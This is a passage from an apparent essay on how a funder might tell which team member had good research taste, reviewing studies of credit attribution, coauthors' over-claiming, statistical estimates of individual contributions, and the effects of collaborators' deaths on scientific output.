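Even a perfect record of who wrote the introduction wouldn't show who picked the problem. An introduction explains why a project was worth doing, and a team can write it after the results are in. The senior author may write it because they know the literature and what reviewers like to read, even though the student chose the topic. Or the adviser may have chosen the topic in a ten-minute conversation and left all the writing to the student. The ecologists surveyed by Logan and colleagues credited lead authors with the idea, and nothing in the macro data contradicts this, because the person who frames a problem need not be the one who found it.

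The overlap between a paper and each author's earlier work gives slightly more direct evidence of who chose the problem. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams*, measured this overlap in topics and references. If three people publish on coral genetics and only one of them has worked on corals before, the topic may well have come from that person. But the other two may have picked it and then looked for a coral specialist. The measure also works badly for researchers who move into a new subject, which is one of the riskiest uses of research taste and the one a person-based funder might most want to see.

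All of these sources share a larger gap, because they cover only published work. Suppose a group considers five projects, and one member rightly argues that the data could never answer the questions in four of them, so the group drops those four. That may have saved the group several years. The fifth becomes a paper, on which this person might be a middle author who contributed a few lines to the discussion. A decision not to pursue a project leaves no text in the paper, so the evidence for it has to come from the group's notes and messages, or from colleagues who remember the argument.

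## Do outsiders and coauthors credit the right person?

If a funder can't tell from a paper who made the decisive choices, it can ask other researchers in the field or the coauthors, but both groups make predictable mistakes. Outsiders often have firm opinions about who was behind a well-known result, but they tend to credit the person they had already heard of. Coauthors tend to credit themselves, even though they were there when the work was done.

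### Credit from outsiders

In 1968, Merton described how outsiders give established scientists more recognition than junior ones who have contributed at least as much. He named this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, summarise his explanation as selective memory, meaning that a scientific community has limited attention and so keeps recognising the people it already knows.

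If a famous professor and an unknown student publish together, most readers will probably credit the professor. If professors chose the question in 70 out of 100 such papers, a reader who always credits the professor would be right 70 times, and nobody who knows only the names could do better. But that reader would be wrong about all 30 students who chose the question themselves, and a funder looking for overlooked talent would most want to find those students.

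*Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) uses citations to estimate how a field divides the credit for a joint paper. When later researchers cite the paper, they usually cite other work on the topic too. If much of that work is by one of the coauthors, the field probably sees the joint paper as part of that person's research.

The method starts with all the later papers that cite the joint paper, and lists everything they cite. Each paper on the list gets a weight, which is the number of later papers that cite it together with the joint paper. The joint paper is on the list too, and its weight is its own citation count. The credit of author i is then

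cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the weight of paper j and Aᵢⱼ is author i's equal share of that paper, such as 1/2 if it has two authors. Dividing each coauthor's credit by the total for all of them gives their shares.

Suppose ten later papers cite the paper the professor and the student wrote together. Eight of them also cite a paper the professor wrote alone, and four cite one the professor wrote with somebody else.

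| Paper | Weight | Professor's credit | Student's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Professor's solo paper | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Professor's paper with somebody else | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 5 |

The professor gets 75% of the credit and the student 25%. If the student had also written a solo follow-up, and all ten later papers cited it, the student would have 15 points as well and the split would be 50–50, even though both had done the same work on the joint paper as before.

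To test the method, Shen and Barabási applied it to 63 multi-author papers that led to Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. In 51 of them (81%), the method gave the laureates the most credit. This is impressive because the laureates' places in the author lists varied widely. Albert Fert, who shared the 2007 physics prize, was the third of nine authors on the winning paper. The method gave him 24% of the credit and none of the other eight more than about 11%.

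The test shows that the method measures reputation well, but not that reputations are accurate, because the prize committees and the citing researchers belong to the same community and may share its mistakes. Shen and Barabási stress that they measure the community's perception of each person's contribution, not the person's actual role.

Jocelyn Bell, then a doctoral student, noticed an odd signal in radio telescope data and followed it up, which led to the discovery of pulsars. This is a very clear case of research taste. The 1974 Nobel Prize went to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and many researchers think she should have shared it. Shen and Barabási's method gives Hewish 25% of the credit for the discovery paper and Bell 19%, slightly less than the third author. They conclude that the committee's choice matched the field's perception. Even if it did, a funder who relied on that perception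 would have missed Bell.

The method sometimes credits the wrong person. Two rival teams published the papers that led to the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, and one astronomer, Alex Filippenko, was an author on both. The method gives him the most credit for each paper, though he was not the intellectual leader of either. Someone who takes part in a lot of important work can therefore look like the person behind it.

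Another disagreement concerns a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers, for which Steven Chu shared the 1997 physics prize. The method gives Chu 24% of the credit and Arthur Ashkin, a coauthor, 40%. Ashkin had developed the technology that made the discovery possible, and later papers often cite that earlier work alongside the joint paper. Counting only papers published after 1985 puts Chu ahead. Neither answer is obviously wrong. The paper depended on good choices Ashkin had made over many years, but those choices don't show who had the better judgment during the joint project.

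Credit can also lead to more credit. Most laureates' shares rose relative to their coauthors' after they won the prize, although the original work had not changed. A prestigious grant could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, so a funder should be careful about treating a grantee's later fame as proof that it chose well.

### Recognition in larger teams

Yang, Ginther and Wu compared the credit authors received with the work they did on 181,289 joint papers. They used Shen and Barabási's method to estimate credit, and LaTeX macros to estimate how much of the writing each author did. On papers with two authors, the first author did 0.2% more work than the last author and received 8% less credit. On papers with six authors, the first author did 42% more work and received 13% less credit. For the same amount of work, first authors therefore received about 92% as much credit as last authors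 in teams of two, but about 61% in teams of six.

They also looked at what predicts which coauthor gets the most credit. Having first published 11 years ago, rather than just starting out, made a bigger difference than having done the largest share of the work. The advantage of a long career was greater in larger teams.

Part of this result comes from the method itself. In the example above, the professor got more credit than the student only because the professor had written other papers. People with long careers have more papers for others to cite, so they would tend to get more credit even if readers had no bias in their favour. The Nobel test offers some reassurance, but 63 prize-winning papers are a small and unusual sample for judging ordinary six-author papers.

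Macros are also a limited measure of work because they show only who did the writing. The gap between writing and credit therefore doesn't show how often outsiders credit the wrong person's judgment. Outsiders may sometimes be right about who had the idea, even if they are only guessing based on fame.

Nobel Prizes show how few members of a large team become known for its work. Yang, Ginther and Wu examined 683 papers that laureates mentioned in their award speeches. The average number of authors rose from 1.5 in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016, while the average number of laureates per paper stayed at about 1.1. By these averages, the share of authors who did not receive the prize rose from about 27% to 76%. The number of authors grew most in physics, from 1.3 to 6.2, and least in chemistry, from 2.0 to 2.8.

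These figures do not show that the committees chose the wrong people. At most three people can share a prize, and they may come from different teams, so most members of a large team will miss out no matter who deserved to win. But a funder can't infer much when someone who worked on a famous discovery did not become famous for it.

Gender may also affect who gets recognised. Yang, Ginther and Wu found that authors with male names were slightly more likely to get the most credit, after accounting for career age and whether they were the main contributor. This would not capture any bias in deciding who becomes an author in the first place. Physics Today's *Women in science face authorship disputes more often than men* describes a survey of 5,575 researchers in which 53% had encountered disagreements about authorship, women more often than men. Sugimoto, one of the survey's researchers, said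 that women wanted clearer guidelines to help them in conversations with the head of the lab. If women lose more of these disputes, outsiders who start from the author list will also give them too little credit.

### What coauthors claim for themselves

Coauthors know much more than outsiders about what happened, but they also have a stake in who gets credit. In *Authors' Contributions Conjecture*, Khovanova (2009) describes asking several sets of friends, separately, how much each had contributed to their joint mathematics papers. In one pair, each claimed 80%. One had suggested the breakthrough idea and thought the other had just typed everything. The other claimed to have done all the work and thought the first had just suggested a good idea.

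These two agree about what happened and disagree only about how much an idea is worth compared with the work of carrying it out. A funder interested in research taste could learn a lot from them if it ignored the percentages. In other cases, Khovanova found that each author sincerely believed the main idea was their own, so a funder would not know whose idea it was.

Overestimating one's own contribution seems to be common in science. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) found that most authors have a biased view of how much they contributed, wherever they appear in the author list.

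The biochemist Daniel Herschlag objected that contributions need not add up to 100%. In *The individual and the team in collaborative science* (2020), he imagines one laboratory with a new technique and another with an important biological question. Neither could make the discovery without the other, so each could reasonably claim all of it. This is the same double counting as in the counterfactual contributions of A, B and C.

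Herschlag is right that a total above 100% does not prove that anyone is mistaken. But people overestimate their share even when the shares must total 100%. Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023), in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, put 291 online workers into teams of three, which tried to solve a riddle by text chat. Each person then divided 100% of the credit among the three members and earned more for an accurate answer. Other workers read the chats and also divided the credit, and the researchers used the average of their ratings as an objective measure of each member's share.

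Members of the three-person teams gave themselves 51% of the credit on average, although the average share can only be about 33%. About 53% of them claimed more than half the credit, while the outside raters gave more than half to only 25%. The raters may have underestimated people who thought hard and wrote little, but that can't explain an average claim of 51%. The participants could reread the chat while they decided, so a complete record of who said what does not stop people from overestimating their part.

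In the riddle task, people could still disagree about whether a clever hint was worth more than the final answer. Lepper and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which teams of three did sums, and each person's contribution was their share of the correct answers. The average claim was still between 41% and 44%, depending on the version of the experiment. When asked to guess their share of the correct answers, participants guessed 40% to 42% on average. They were wrong about a simple count, so the problem is not just that people value their own kind of work more highly.

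Participants who overestimated their scores on a science quiz were no more likely than others to claim too much credit for the riddle, so discounting the claims of people who seem overconfident may not fix the problem.

### Larger teams and larger rewards

Over-claiming may be worse in larger teams. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley argue that people focus more on their own contributions than on other people's, and that larger groups have more contributions to overlook. In their first experiment, 699 business students estimated how much of their study group's work they had done, according to PsyPost, which also reports similar results for academic authors. In some groups of eight or more, the claims added up to over 140%, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*. In a group of eight, a total of 140% means an average claim of 17.5% instead of 12.5%,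 which would not look suspicious on its own.

The Canadian fellowship applicants whom Donner and Vincent-Lamarre studied fit this pattern. Their average claims added up to 128% for two-author papers and 155% for three-author papers. These totals are evidence against Donner and Vincent-Lamarre's assumption that overestimation does not depend on the number of coauthors. But team size can't be the only factor, because Lepper and colleagues' teams of three claimed about 153% in total, more than the 140% claimed in much larger study groups.

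Grant applicants also have a reason to exaggerate their contributions. In an online experiment with teams of two, Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) rewarded some participants for honest estimates of their contributions and others for high ones. Men and women overestimated equally when rewarded for honesty, and Lepper and colleagues, who paid for accuracy, also found no difference between them. But when Kinnl, Moeller and Walter rewarded high estimates, men exaggerated more than women. A funder who takes applicants' claims at face value may therefore favour men, even if men and women have the same private beliefs about what they did.

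### Asking people about one another

Small changes to the questions can reduce over-claiming. Chicago Booth Review's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* reports that participants over-claimed less when they first estimated how much the others had contributed, and even when they only listed the other members' names. A funder could easily add such a step to an application form. But it may have a drawback. In four experiments, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, found that considering others' contributions made major contributors less satisfied and less interested in working together again.

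People also claim less excess credit when their team discusses who contributed what. When Lepper and colleagues let teams talk about their contributions and told them that teammates would see their claims, the average excess in the riddle task fell from about 18 percentage points to 12.5. In the task with sums, they could separate the effect of discussion from that of publicity. When claims were public, 43% of people in teams that had no discussion claimed a higher rank in their team than they had earned, compared with 24% in teams that had one. Only 51 people were in the version without discussion, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Waiting three days before asking about the riddle made little difference, but funders often ask about work that is several years old.

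Lepper and colleagues suggest asking for a ranking instead of percentages. In the riddle task, 70% of participants claimed a larger share than the raters gave them, but only 36% claimed a higher rank. This is partly because a ranking of three people leaves fewer ways to be wrong. For example, someone who deserves 45% of the credit and claims 90% may still be right that they contributed the most.

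*Percentage-based Author Contribution Index* suggests that all coauthors agree on each person's percentage contribution before publication and print the percentages in the paper. This would at least prevent the total from exceeding 100%, but the percentages could still be inaccurate, since a student may not want to argue with the person who runs the lab.

A single percentage of credit is also a poor measure of research taste. *Authorship Matrix* proposes separate scores for ideas, work, writing and stewardship, meaning responsibility for the paper as a whole. In its case study, a graduate student first claimed at least 50% of the credit. The senior author then asked for separate estimates, and the student claimed 80% of the work but only 30% of the ideas. The weighted total was 52.5%, close to the original claim, but a funder assessing the student's research taste would learn much more from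 the 30%.

A stricter approach has each team member divide the credit among only the others. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman studied rules of this kind. A rule is impartial if nobody's answer affects their own share. It is consensual if, whenever everyone's answers fit a single division of the credit, the team uses that division. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) reports that for three people they found exactly one rule that is both.

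Suppose A, B and C use this rule. B thinks A contributed twice as much as C, C thinks A contributed twice as much as B, and A thinks B and C contributed equally. These answers all fit a split of 50% for A and 25% each for B and C.

Suppose instead that A thinks B contributed three times as much as C. A's share depends only on what B and C think, so it stays at 50%. B's share depends on A's and C's answers, which imply that A, B and C contributed in the ratio 6:3:1, so B gets 30%. C's share depends on A's and B's answers, which imply a ratio of 2:3:1, so C gets 16.7%. The shares add up to only 96.7%, because the members disagree and the rule can't assign the rest without letting someone influence their own share. That would be awkward when dividing money, but it hardly matters to a funder who wants to compare people.

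The rule removes the reward for exaggerating one's own contribution, but B and C can still agree to rate each other highly at A's expense. A student who will soon need a reference from A may rate A generously. Coauthors may also assume that the best idea came from the most famous member of the team, an example of the Matthew effect.

The rule also can't give people information they lack. People over-claim partly because they know their own work better than they know other people's, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Herschlag compares this to living with a roommate. You remember every time you cleaned up after them, but may not notice when they clean up after you. A student may never hear about the weak ideas a supervisor rejected before the project began, and the supervisor may never hear about the analyses the student tried and abandoned. If they can rate only each other, each has to judge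 the work they know least about.

Personal feelings can also distort the answers. *Who's Really Doing the Work* notes that people who take more credit than they deserve are less well liked, and that their collaborators do not believe they did as much as they say, even when they may have. So the funder may be unable to tell whether a coauthor's low rating reflects what the person did or irritation at how much credit they claimed.

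Questions about particular decisions are probably more useful than questions about each person's share of the credit. In the hypothetical project on a misleading safety test, a funder could separately ask the engineer and the head of the group who first argued that the strange results were worth keeping. If both name the student, that is better evidence than any percentage, because neither of them gains from saying so.

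## Can statistics separate a person from their team?

Most researchers work with several people over a career. If results tend to be better when one person is on the team, whoever the others are, that is evidence about the person, and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty. Sports analysts rate players similarly, by comparing how a team scores with and without them. Economists apply the idea to joint papers and patents to estimate person effects, meaning what each individual adds to their teams' results.

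### Why partners have to change

If a joint result is the sum of what each member adds, comparing teams that share members can show each person's contribution, even if nobody works alone or records who did what. Suppose A and B together score 10, A and C score 7, and B and C score 5. A does 3 points better with B than with C, so B must add 3 more than C. Since B and C total 5, B adds 4 and C adds 1, which leaves 6 for A.

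If A and B only ever work together and score 10, their results don't show how much each contributes. A might add 6 and B 4, or A might add all 10. Adding C doesn't help if A and B stay together, because a score of 11 for all three shows only that C adds 1. For the same reason, statistics can't separate the contributions of a professor and a laboratory manager who sign every paper together, however many papers they write.

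Changing partners doesn't always reveal how much each person contributes. If B and C had never worked together, the first two scores would show that B adds 3 more than C, but A could add 6 or 7 or almost anything else. A solo paper by any of the three would determine all three contributions. Bonhomme's *Teams* (2021) gives an example, adapted here, in which two solo papers make it possible to score five people. V and W each publish alone, which gives their scores. X works with V, so subtracting V's score from the joint result gives X's. Y works with W and X, and Z works only with Y, so two more subtractions give Y's score and then Z's.

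But every result also contains luck, and the subtractions carry it into the scores. Z's score depends on all five results, so if each contains a random error of the same typical size, the typical error in Z's score is √5 (about 2.2) times as large as the error in V's.

Luck can also change the score of someone who did not work on the lucky paper. Suppose B and C's paper happens to benefit from a surge of interest and scores 9 instead of 5. The same arithmetic now gives 4 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, so A drops from first to second.

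These errors would largely cancel out over many papers and many partners, but most researchers don't have enough of either. The errors then exaggerate the differences between people. Even if all researchers were equally good, their estimated scores would vary because some would have lucky papers and others unlucky ones.

Bonhomme measured this exaggeration among 6,509 economists who had each published at least five articles between 1995 and 1999, scoring each article by its journal's quality. Without a correction for luck, the estimated role of differences between authors was too large by 33% for solo articles, 69% for articles with two authors and 91% for articles with three. These economists were unusually productive and made up about a tenth of the authors in the original data. The exaggeration grew when Bonhomme included authors with fewer articles.

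Luck also makes it harder to tell whether strong researchers work with each other. When the data give a more precise estimate of a pair's combined contribution than of each partner's share, overestimating one partner tends to mean underestimating the other, so good researchers seem to have weaker partners than they really do. Bonhomme also studied American inventors with patents in computers and communications. The uncorrected estimates suggested that strong inventors tended slightly to work with weak ones, but the corrected estimates showed the opposite.

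### How much does a joint paper reveal about one author?

After the correction, differences between economists explained about 33% of the variation in journal quality among solo articles, 19% among two-author articles and 14% among three-author articles. The last two figures are for all coauthors combined. Splitting them equally gives about 10% for each of two authors and 5% for each of three, so a three-author article is very weak evidence about any one of its authors. Other factors, including luck and other things the model leaves out, accounted for more than half of the variation regardless of the number of authors.

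For solo articles, one can use the same estimates to work out how far to discount a good record. Suppose an economist's work has scored 10 points above average. The best guess for the next article is about 3.4 points above average if that record is based on one article, and about 7.2 if it is based on five. This assumes that luck is independent across articles.

Like a counterfactual contribution, a person effect covers everything someone brings to a team, not just research taste. Bonhomme's model also assumes that people don't choose their teams using advance knowledge of which projects will turn out unusually well. But someone with excellent taste might have some of that knowledge, and could join promising projects, add little to them and still have a high estimated effect. A funder might accept that, since spotting good projects is part of taste, but would want to know whether the person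 can also start one. A researcher who is invited onto every promising project because they own a rare microscope could also have a high estimated effect.

### Does the best member or the weakest matter more?

Many people who believe in research taste think one person with excellent judgment can raise a whole team by giving it the right question. If so, adding up the members is the wrong model, because a team's results would depend mainly on its best member. But the results could instead depend mainly on the weakest member, since a mistake in the experiment may make even a brilliant question worth little.

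Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, let the data choose between these possibilities. They used 24 million papers by 13 million authors, along with patents, and measured results by citations. In their model, a team of n people with individual indices a₁ to aₙ gets the result

y = βₙ × [(a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ).

The part in brackets, together with the outer power, is a generalised mean of the members' indices. The exponent ρ sets how much weight the mean gives to members with high and low indices. The factor βₙ represents how much teams of that size gain from working together. If the factor for a solo author is 1, a person's index is their expected result when working alone.

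The choice of exponent matters a great deal when the two members have unequal indices, such as 2 and 20.

| Exponent ρ | Type of mean | Mean of 2 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large and positive | Approaches the maximum | 20 |
| 1 | Arithmetic | 11 |
| Close to 0 | Geometric | 6.3 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 3.6 |
| −1.49 | Ahmadpoor and Jones's median for papers | 3.1 |
| Very large and negative | Approaches the minimum | 2 |

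Ahmadpoor and Jones found that the weaker member counts for more in every field. The median exponent was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents, so the harmonic mean, which has an exponent of −1, is a reasonable approximation to both. The median factor for a two-person team was 2.05. With the harmonic mean, the pair would get about 3.6 × 2.05, or 7.5, which is much more than the weaker member would get alone but much less than the stronger one would.

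Improving the weaker member has the larger effect. Doubling their index from 2 to 4 would raise the pair's expected result from 7.5 to 13.7, while doubling the stronger member's index from 20 to 40 would raise it only to 7.8.

This also affects what a funder can infer from a success. Suppose a pair gets a result of 41, and dividing by 2.05 gives a mean index of 20. If the harmonic mean is right, the members could both have an index of 20, or they could have 12 and 60, or 11 and 110. The lower index must be between 10 and 20, while the higher one could be anything from 20 up, so a funder learns more about the lower-index member from a joint success. If the best member determined the result, one member would have an index of 20 and the other's could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

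Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimates are encouraging for someone looking for overlooked talent. On those estimates, an excellent paper by a famous professor and an unknown student would probably not have done so well if the student had been weak, even though readers tend to credit the professor. A poor paper is little evidence against the stronger member of an unequal pair.

But the result does not show that choosing the question matters less than the rest of the work, because the index gives each person a single number that does not distinguish judgment from technical skill. If a paper needs both a good question and a sound experiment, the person with good taste may be indispensable even though taste alone is not enough.

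The same pattern can also come from how a professor assigns ideas. A professor with ten ideas may give the best two to the strongest collaborators and the rest to beginners. The papers with beginners would then do worse partly because the ideas were worse, but the model would attribute the whole difference to the beginners.

Citations are also a poor measure of unusual work that takes a long time to gain recognition. Ahmadpoor and Jones left out teams of more than eight people, which excluded many papers from large laboratories. It is unknown whether weaker members would still have more influence than stronger ones in a group of forty. One weak member may do little harm there because someone else can check or redo their part, and a leader's choice of direction may affect far more people.

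### When the combination matters

Bonhomme tested for complementarity without assuming that a team's result is any kind of mean. The method sorts people into a few types and estimates the average result for every pair of types. When economists were sorted into four types, those in the top type scored an average of 14.9 working alone, 23.3 working with each other, and 10.1 working with someone of the next type down. This fits Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding that a weaker partner pulls down the result.

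Pairs of the next type scored 3.8. So if two economists of each type formed two matched pairs, their papers would score about 27 in total, and if they formed two mixed pairs, about 20. The extra 7 points come from how the same four people are paired. A rule such as the Shapley value could divide those points among them, but no amount of data would show that the points belonged to any one person.

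Inventors showed a similar pattern in citations to their patents. Two inventors of the top type scored 113 together, a mixed pair scored 53, and two inventors of the next type down scored 27.

One result suggests that solo work can be a poor guide to who is a good collaborator. The two lowest types of economist did almost equally badly alone, with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. But with a partner from the top type, the lowest type scored 11.3 and the second lowest only 4.1. Perhaps some people in the lowest type are good at developing other people's ideas but bad at finding their own. Or they may be students whose famous supervisors get them into better journals. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

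Complementarity is too weak to make individual estimates useless. It explained only about 2% of the variation in economists' joint results and 5% to 8% of the variation in inventors'. The figure for inventors fell below 1% when Bonhomme also modelled how they form teams. Adding up two people's individual estimates may therefore be a fair approximation for most pairs, but it may misjudge the combinations of very good people that a funder cares about most.

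### People and their employers

A researcher's results also depend on the institution, which supplies equipment, colleagues and often a direction. Economists separate the two contributions by following people who change employers. The less an inventor's output changes after a move, the more of it is probably due to the inventor rather than the employer.

*Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) compares the contributions of inventors and firms using 37 years of American patents. The sample covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern, where two of the researchers work. The researchers estimated that inventors' human capital, the skills and knowledge people take with them, is 5 to 10 times as important as the firm's capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others.

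Producing many good patents isn't the same as choosing good problems, so the earlier estimate supports betting on people less strongly than it seems to. *The role of human capital* (Liu, Mao and Tian, 2023) examined both, using data on 204,678 inventors at 5,722 American firms from 1970 to 2003. Inventors were six to eight times as important as firms in explaining the number of patents and the citations they received, close to the earlier estimate. But inventors and firms were about equally important in explaining whether inventors explored, by drawing on knowledge outside the existing domain, or built on what was already there.

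The choice between exploring and building on existing work is part of strategic taste, so this finding is more relevant to a person-based funder than the larger ratio. Liu and colleagues suggest that firms have more influence on this choice because coworkers help generate ideas and the firm helps decide which ones to pursue. They found some support for this in the effects of court rulings that made it harder for employees with trade secrets to join other companies. After these rulings, firms mattered more for the direction of the work, but not for the number of patents or citations. Inventors who can't easily leave may have less say in what they work on.

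A researcher's record may be adventurous because their employer is. Some researchers with cautious records might explore if they could, and funding people rather than projects might reveal this.

These studies separate an inventor's contribution from the firm's, which is easier than separating it from the team's. Liu and colleagues gave every inventor on a patent full credit for it, and report similar results when they split the credit evenly. Either way, an inventor who always works with one brilliant colleague will look good, even if both move to the same new firm. Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that talented inventors tend to join firms that have weak capabilities but employ other talented inventors. Many talented inventors therefore have talented colleagues, which makes it harder to tell whose judgment is behind their patents.

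The answer also depends on what one measures. *Inventor Returns and Mobility* (Harhoff, Heller and Momtaz, 2024) found that firm and industry explain more than half of the variation in inventors' returns in German data. High earnings may be a worse guide to an inventor's ability than their patents are.

### How chance can look like talent

Statistical models can show large differences between people even when the data contain none. The longest-running debate about this concerns chief executives. Many studies have estimated the "CEO effect", the share of variation in company profits that coincides with who was in charge. Most estimates are around 15%.

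Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that these studies had attributed chance variation to leadership. Fitza first estimated a CEO effect of 17.7% from real profits, then replaced the profits with random numbers and repeated the analysis with the same companies and executives. The executives could not have influenced the random numbers, but they still appeared to explain 13.3% of the variation. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

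The false effect arises because each executive has only a few years in the data, and the average of a few random numbers is rarely the same as the average of the next few. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) repeated the exercise with 3,627 executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years. After giving each company its own average, the analysis needs another 2,228 averages to distinguish the executives. By chance, those averages should explain 2,228/20,348, or 10.9%, of the variation in profits. Quigley and Graffin got 11.0% with random profits.

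They thought Fitza had drawn the wrong conclusion. A standard adjustment for the number of averages reduced the CEO effect to zero in the random data but left 13.0% in the real data. With multilevel models, which they considered more suitable for executives grouped within companies, the effect was about 22% for real profits and 0.1% for random ones. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that the effect was still mostly luck under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies.

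The same arithmetic applies to the comparison between inventors and firms. Liu and colleagues had about 1.25 million yearly observations, or six for each inventor and more than 200 for each firm. Even if patent counts were random, inventors would appear to explain about 16% of the variation and firms less than 0.5%. Estimates that don't correct for this will overstate the importance of inventors. They would also understate the influence of firms on both exploration and building on existing work, where inventors and firms appeared roughly equal.

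Random numbers are also too simple a model of luck, because real luck often lasts. A boom can make a mayor's whole term look successful. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) presents a test that allows for this. It shuffles the order in which the leaders of each city, company or team served, keeping the length of each term the same. If leaders matter, their real terms should match the changes in performance better than the shuffled ones.

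For employment in American cities, the shuffled mayors "explained" 61% of the variation, or 52.5% after the standard adjustment. Much of this came from lasting differences between cities. Even with those removed, mayors assigned to random periods explained 34%, or 21% after the adjustment. The real mayors explained no more of the variation than chance would predict.

Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance, but clear evidence that coaches matter in sport. A separate paper of theirs, *How Much Do Coaches Matter*, estimates that coaches generally explain about 20% to 30% of the variation in a team's success. So the test they used does find leaders who make a difference, but it would usually miss an effect as small as 5%, and chief executives may still matter a little.

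Lasting luck is probably common in research. Someone who starts working on a topic shortly before it becomes fashionable may publish five papers that all benefit from the fashion. Whether the early choice was good taste or an accident, the five papers are not five separate tests of it. If luck has a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them, the five are only as informative as 1.7 independent papers. For the economist whose five solo articles averaged 10 points above the norm, the best guess for an article on a new topic would fall from 7.2 points above average to 4.6. Even that may be too high, because Bonhomme's correction assumes independent luck and would count a long lucky run as ability.

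A better test is whether the estimates predict results that the analyst has not used. Bonhomme sorted inventors into types using their patents from 1995 to 1999 and then looked at their joint patents from 2000 to 2005. The types that had done better before still did better, and pairs of top inventors still did best, but the differences were smaller. Luck that was independent between the two periods could not have produced this pattern, but a good employer or a fashionable field could have. Bonhomme did not account for where the inventors worked, and many may have kept the same jobs and partners.

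Berry and Fowler note that neither their test nor earlier ones can estimate any single leader's effect with statistical confidence. The tests can show that some coaches are better than others, but not which ones. A funder has the harder task of choosing between particular applicants, often with fewer results for each than a coach gets in one season.

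## What happens when researchers change teams?

When a researcher leaves a team, a funder can see how each does without the other. In the example of A, B and C, it was only a guess that B and C would have reached 20 without A. If A takes a job elsewhere, B and C have to choose their next question without A, and A has to choose one with new colleagues. A departure can also separate two people who had signed every paper together, which had made it impossible to distinguish their contributions statistically.

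Comparing results before and after a move can mislead, because people usually leave for reasons connected to how the work is going. If a researcher leaves because the group has run out of good ideas, the remaining members' work would have declined anyway. If a university hires someone just after a lucky success, that person's next results will probably be worse wherever they work. Economists therefore look for departures unrelated to how the work was going, and the clearest case is a sudden death.

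### When a collaborator dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) searched obituaries for 10,349 eminent life scientists in the United States and found 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research. They followed 5,267 coauthors of those 112, all faculty at American medical schools, and compared them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. They weighted each paper by how often its journal is cited.

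After a scientist's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% and showed no sign of recovering. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the joint papers stopped. But the coauthors also published about 5% fewer papers with other people, even though they presumably had more time to write them.

The average star had 47 coauthors, so a loss of 8% each adds up to the output of nearly four average coauthors. This overestimates the number of papers lost, because a paper that two coauthors would have written together counts twice. The total still suggests that an eminent scientist can matter a great deal to other people's work.

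Most of these coauthors were not working with the star when the star died. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last about nine years before the death. If the losses came mainly from interrupted projects, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than the rest. They did slightly worse, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

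Similarity of subject mattered more. The quarter of coauthors whose own papers shared the most keywords with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6.5% for the others. Neither working at the same institution nor the star's connections to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made a clear difference. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that the survivors had lost a source of ideas.

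This is suggestive evidence about research taste, because someone who last wrote a paper with the star nine years ago may still have been asking the star which experiments were worth running. But the extra loss among coauthors close to the star's subject is only just statistically significant, and it could have another explanation. A subject may become less fashionable when its best-known champion dies, which would make it harder for people who work on it to get into good journals even if they had never taken the star's advice. Coauthors who had only ever appeared alongside the star in the middle of author lists, and may barely have known the star, had no net loss, which counts a little against this explanation.

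Other people may also make up for what the coauthors no longer do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star died, scientists who had never collaborated with the star published more in the star's field, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. In the working-paper version, which covers 452 deaths, the increase averaged 8.6%. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the field's leader during the leader's lifetime. They resemble D, who would have given B and C a different direction if A had not been there. The coauthors' losses are therefore a poor measure of what the field lost, and some of the directions the star had not taken turned out to be good.

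### Knowledge that belongs to a pair

Most researchers are not stars, and losing an ordinary colleague seems to do a different kind of damage. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared the 14,150 co-inventors of the inventors who died with the 13,350 co-inventors of their living matches.

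Eight years after an inventor died, their co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15% lower. Inventors who had worked for the same employer as the deceased, but had never invented anything with them, had no such losses. They patented slightly more, perhaps because they gained access to resources or promotions. People who had invented with the surviving co-inventors but not with the deceased showed no detectable effect.

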